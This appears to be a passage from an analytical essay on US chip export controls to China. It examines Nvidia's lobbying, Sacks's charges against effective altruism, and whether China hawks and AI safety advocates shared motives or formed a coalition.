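Nvidia opposed the bill. The company stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, and it told Washington that the bill was the work of AI "doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity. Republicans who supported the bill were shocked to be cast as followers of a left-wing panic.

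Nvidia's description didn't fit the bill's supporters well. Microsoft and Amazon backed it because they wanted priority access to scarce chips, according to CCE Online News, and China hawks backed it to keep the chips from Beijing. Banks, Warren and Bannon could oppose Nvidia's sales to China without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The Horizon fellow is some evidence for Nvidia's description, but the Examiner doesn't name a safety-funded group that wrote the bill or ran the campaign for it, and the joint letters it describes came from two senators.

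Bannon had also taken the same side as AI safety advocates earlier in 2025, against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a coalition that included Bernie Sanders, union leaders and religious conservatives. This was a real alliance, but it was about state laws rather than chips.

The GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defence bill in December 2025, within two days of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meeting Trump and congressional leaders. The timing suggests that Nvidia's lobbying worked. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, credits the industry with the removal. If safety funders and hawks did have an alliance in Congress, Nvidia, which had a great deal of money at stake, was able to defeat it.

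### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that rich effective altruists had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His evidence included polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. People often lump this charge together with Nvidia's, but the two were about different things.

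Sacks's billion-dollar figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt reasonably named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor, but the figure covers everything these donors spent on studying or reducing the risk. The grant for chip export controls was $240,597, about 0.02 percent of the total. That percentage understates spending on the controls, since think tanks also use general grants for that work, but it shows that Sacks's figure has little to do with them.

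Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. He also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That is a good answer on public opinion, but it doesn't help much with chip controls, where a few well-placed experts can matter more than the public.

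Sacks had a political as well as a professional interest in the charge that billionaires were buying public fear. He had long argued that light regulation was the way to beat China, and the charge helped him dismiss people who disagreed. By May 2026 he had left the AI post but was still involved in policy. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that he and Mark Zuckerberg had played a key part in lobbying Trump not to sign the order. He also co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, according to Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

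Other officials also attacked effective altruism. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini links these attacks to the administration's resistance to AI regulation.

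### The H200 and remote access

Days after the GAIN AI Act failed, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to China. The January 2026 terms included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a 25 percent tariff, according to CNAS (2026).

Think tanks that had received money from AI safety funders were among the critics of the policy. CNAS cited CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. This makes it hard to sell chips to Chinese companies without the military getting them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that the policy would help China build better frontier models and that officials would struggle to enforce its conditions.

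Hawks in Congress objected too. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. A Horizon fellow had worked on export controls at Mast's committee, but the Examiner gives no dates for the fellowship and doesn't connect it to the bill. Mast and the think tanks opposed the same decision, but that alone doesn't amount to a joint campaign.

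The Institute for Security and Technology also warned about remote access, in which a Chinese company that can't import a chip rents time on one in another country. The institute called this the "path of least resistance" around the controls and discussed a bill in Congress that would bring some kinds of remote access under export control law.

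## Did the two groups want chip controls for the same reasons?

The two groups' reasons only partly overlapped. Hawks support the controls because they want America to stay stronger than China, and that reason will hold for as long as the rivalry does. Safety advocates tend to see chips as a way to make AI developers follow rules, and some would give up the controls in exchange for a treaty. But many people hold a mix of these views, and safety advocates disagree about how hawkish their own policy experts are.

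### The security case

The hawks' argument starts with the Chinese military, which regards AI as central to its modernisation and shares technology with civilian companies under a policy called Military-Civil Fusion. For these reasons, *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It describes Chinese chips as at least one generation behind American ones, and cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American chips as evidence of how much China needs them.

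This argument works even if AI never becomes dangerous in itself. It also appeals to people who aren't especially hawkish. Bonnie Jenkins was the State Department's senior arms control official under Biden. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, Jenkins (2026) treats chip controls as part of a system America has built over decades, which also covers military equipment and weapons of mass destruction. She thinks the country should accept lost sales to protect its strategic advantages.

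### The safety case

Safety advocates have three main reasons for wanting control over chips. The first is that chips make AI easier to regulate. People can copy software endlessly, but a government can count chips and refuse to supply them.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international scheme that relies on chip controls. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the rules that now govern civilian nuclear power. Member countries would regulate their own AI companies, in particular by checking the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. They would share the benefits of AI with poorer members, perhaps through cash or cheap access to models. They would also keep chips away from countries that stayed out, so that nobody could get ahead by ignoring the rules. A member that broke the rules could lose access to the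 best chips and models.

In this scheme, export controls are the penalty that makes safety rules enforceable, and the rules would bind American companies too. O'Keefe still wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead, but he leaves open whether China could join. He warns that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. He published the proposal almost two years after the October 2022 rule, so it isn't evidence of what officials were thinking then. The nearest earlier version is Khan's 2021 suggestion that governments cut off unsafe developers.

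The second reason is that a large lead gives a country time to stop and test a dangerous model without its rival overtaking it. Buchanan also defends the controls as a way to gain time, but he wants to use that time to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Discussing that goal, he told ChinaTalk that America would get "zero points" if it built a lead and then wasted it. As a warning, he cited the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun much of Europe in the Second.

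The third reason is leverage in negotiations. In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed a way to get Beijing to slow down too in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so America should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries. Cutting off chips is the obvious way to carry out such a threat. But controls provide leverage only if Washington is prepared to lift them, and a hawk who wants China to stay in second place would have no reason to do that.

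The safety and hawkish arguments for controls often appear together. In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, gives three benefits of having more compute than China: more research at home, more customers for American AI, and more government influence over how people develop and use the technology. A hawk would welcome all three, while a safety advocate would care most about the last. An earlier Transformer article warned that dropping the controls could let China win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it called possibly catastrophic. But it also said people could reasonably debate whether slowing China down was good at all.

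### What Buchanan's account says about motive

Buchanan said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He told ChinaTalk that officials justified them by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that everything they said was true. This explains how departments that had never thought about AGI could agree to the controls, but it is much weaker evidence of why Buchanan wanted them. People often have one reason for wanting a policy and give their colleagues another, and both reasons can be sincere.

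In the same interview, he traced his conviction about compute to the scaling laws and to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Washington should pay less attention to data and more to compute. So he was motivated partly by an early belief in powerful AI, not only by concerns about nuclear weapons and codebreaking. The rule's focus on data-centre chips also suggests this, though supercomputers for weapons research need fast connections too.

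Buchanan believed AI would be powerful, but the dangers he stressed were that other countries would put it to military use faster than America and that America would lose its lead, rather than that AI would escape human control. On this evidence, he looks more like a security expert who took AI seriously early than a safety advocate who borrowed the hawks' arguments. The other officials involved may have had different reasons.

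Transformer reports that some Biden officials came to believe AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would gain lasting dominance. People who believe this expect AI to become very powerful, as many safety advocates do, but conclude that America must build it first. Transformer says these ideas spread in the administration after ChatGPT's release, so they probably explain the later controls better than the October 2022 rule.

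Since then, it has become even harder to infer people's motives from what they expect of AI. In December 2026 Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, published *Recursive Self-Denial*, which treated recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over technology controls. This is the idea that AI systems could develop better AI systems, which would then do the same. Safety advocates worried about it long before most of Washington did, but now someone with purely military concerns may worry about it too.

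### Where they disagree

The two groups disagree most clearly about rules for American AI companies. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicted that safety advocates would next ask for independent safety audits and location verification for chips. A hawk can fully support location verification, as Tom Cotton did, and still oppose audits for fear of slowing America down.

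Opponents of regulation often make that argument. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, carried a warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. But many who make the argument are companies and investors that dislike chip controls. The trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter ones. And some hawks accept regulation, as Bannon did when he defended state AI laws.

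The two groups also disagree about talks with Beijing. Pause AI, one of the most radical safety groups, wants a worldwide pause under a treaty that China also signs. Such proposals are politically risky in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported.

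Some people on the right want a deal with China on AI. Mark Beall argued for one in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. He recalled telling someone in Beijing that America and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If many Chinese officials share this view, they may see a treaty as another means of keeping China down, and chip controls would hardly reassure them.

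By September 2026 a broad agreement to slow AI looked unlikely, though Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. Even people who want talks disagree about what the talks should cover. Helen Toner, who has been at CSET since its founding and became its interim director in 2025, described a discussion whose Chinese organisers disagreed about whether to focus on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she said the two countries had not agreed on what the problem was.

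The two groups disagree most deeply about whether America should race to build AGI at all. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it. A hawk might see the programme as a complement to chip controls, because it would speed America up while the controls slowed China down. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone would see the programme as bringing that danger closer.

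### The dispute among safety advocates

That month, users of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, argued about whether the movement had encouraged the race. The argument took place in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a long-running thread. On 19 November Ben_West wrote that defence leaders were now listening to people like them. He gave the example of *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China.

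The next day the commenter MichaelDickens objected that the overwhelming majority of effective altruists working on AI safety seemed to think arms races were bad. If so, the commission had not been listening to them. Another commenter, Habryka, was less sure, having heard that a large part of the policy community around Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", and that several of its leaders basically agreed with what Aschenbrenner wrote about China.

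Habryka called this mostly rumour and gave it about a 50 percent chance of being true. He asked Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, both associated with Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny to explain their views, but none of them replied in the thread.

Later on 20 November, a commenter called Dicentra gave a very different account, describing CSET under Matheny as "very anti-escalatory towards China". Dicentra said that CSET's early research had shown Chinese AI to be less advanced than many people in Washington believed, and that effective altruists had helped with it partly because they thought exaggerated fears made an arms race more likely. Dicentra was writing from memory and under a pseudonym, but Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET lend the account some support, since they included a warning about chasing technological superiority.

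Habryka answered that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness, and that everything Habryka had read in their favour was about beating China. Dicentra agreed that the controls were harder to square with a policy of avoiding escalation, but suggested that some safety advocates liked them because they held China back without directly speeding up American progress towards AGI. Most hawks wouldn't share this reason, because faster American progress would also widen the lead they want, even though it wouldn't help people who fear the technology itself.

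Habryka and Dicentra may both be right, because they were talking about different people. Dicentra's description fits the cautious papers that Flynn and Khan wrote at CSET, and Habryka's fits Buchanan, a self-described maximalist. Habryka also suspected, but was unsure, that people became more hawkish after moving to Washington, where it is damaging to say that there's no hurry to beat China.

Opinion may also have shifted over time. A commenter called AGB recalled that "we need to beat China" had been the movement's mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out, when officials were finishing the October 2022 rule. AGB's main evidence was an August 2022 blog post that named China as the biggest obstacle to slowing AI through regulation. Ben_West remembered things differently. The post shows that at least one prominent writer on AI risk took the Chinese threat seriously at the time, though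 it isn't enough to establish what the whole movement thought.

On 22 November Habryka came across Davis's article in Jacobin and found it biased and wrong in places, though some of its basic points matched what Habryka had heard. That overlap is only weak support for Davis, since Habryka was comparing the article with rumours.

Toner's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from funding. She comes from the AI safety community, and even Habryka credited her with a lot of writing against hawkish views of China. But she told ChinaTalk that most of her colleagues at CSET are not "AGI-pilled", meaning that they don't share the community's expectations about AGI. Many of the people whose salaries Open Philanthropy helped pay therefore probably supported or opposed chip controls for reasons unrelated to its fears about AI.

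Some safety advocates oppose the controls outright. They want both countries to pause, and think that requires trust as well as leverage. The controls damage trust, and if the controls work, they may also make America less willing to stop, because it would be giving up a larger lead. This is a serious objection to the argument from leverage. Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on a government that wants a mutual slowdown, but Biden's officials imposed the controls in 2022, and Trump's kept them in 2025, for other reasons.

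Others worry that grants for the "national security" side of AI safety mostly help America dominate China and do little to make AI safer. Defenders reply that funders can choose projects carefully. Tracking chips, for instance, helps enforce an existing law.

### Alliance, coalition or overlap

In an alliance, the two groups agree to act together. Evidence of an alliance would include messages or minutes in which funders and hawks agreed on a plan and divided the work. A bargain would count too, such as hawks backing safety audits in return for help with chip controls. A grant would also count if it required the recipient to campaign for a hawk's bill.

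A single-issue coalition requires much less. Its members might sign a joint letter or lobby for the same bill, each for their own reasons, and oppose each other soon afterward. The 2025 campaign to protect state AI laws was one such coalition. Evidence that safety groups and hawks openly campaigned together for a particular chip control would be enough to show that they formed one on chips.

The two groups can overlap without any contact between them, because the same person can fear AI and want America to beat China. Useful evidence of such people's reasons includes what they wrote before they had power and what they choose when the two aims conflict. For example, they might have to decide whether to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty that inspectors could check, or whether to accept rules that slowed American companies.

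Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to hold both views. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while keeping chips from their rivals, a strategy he credited to a RAND draft, according to Transformer. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could share in the benefits if they became democracies, whereas O'Keefe would ask them only to follow safety rules. But by October 2026 Amodei was among the company heads calling for AI development to slow down.
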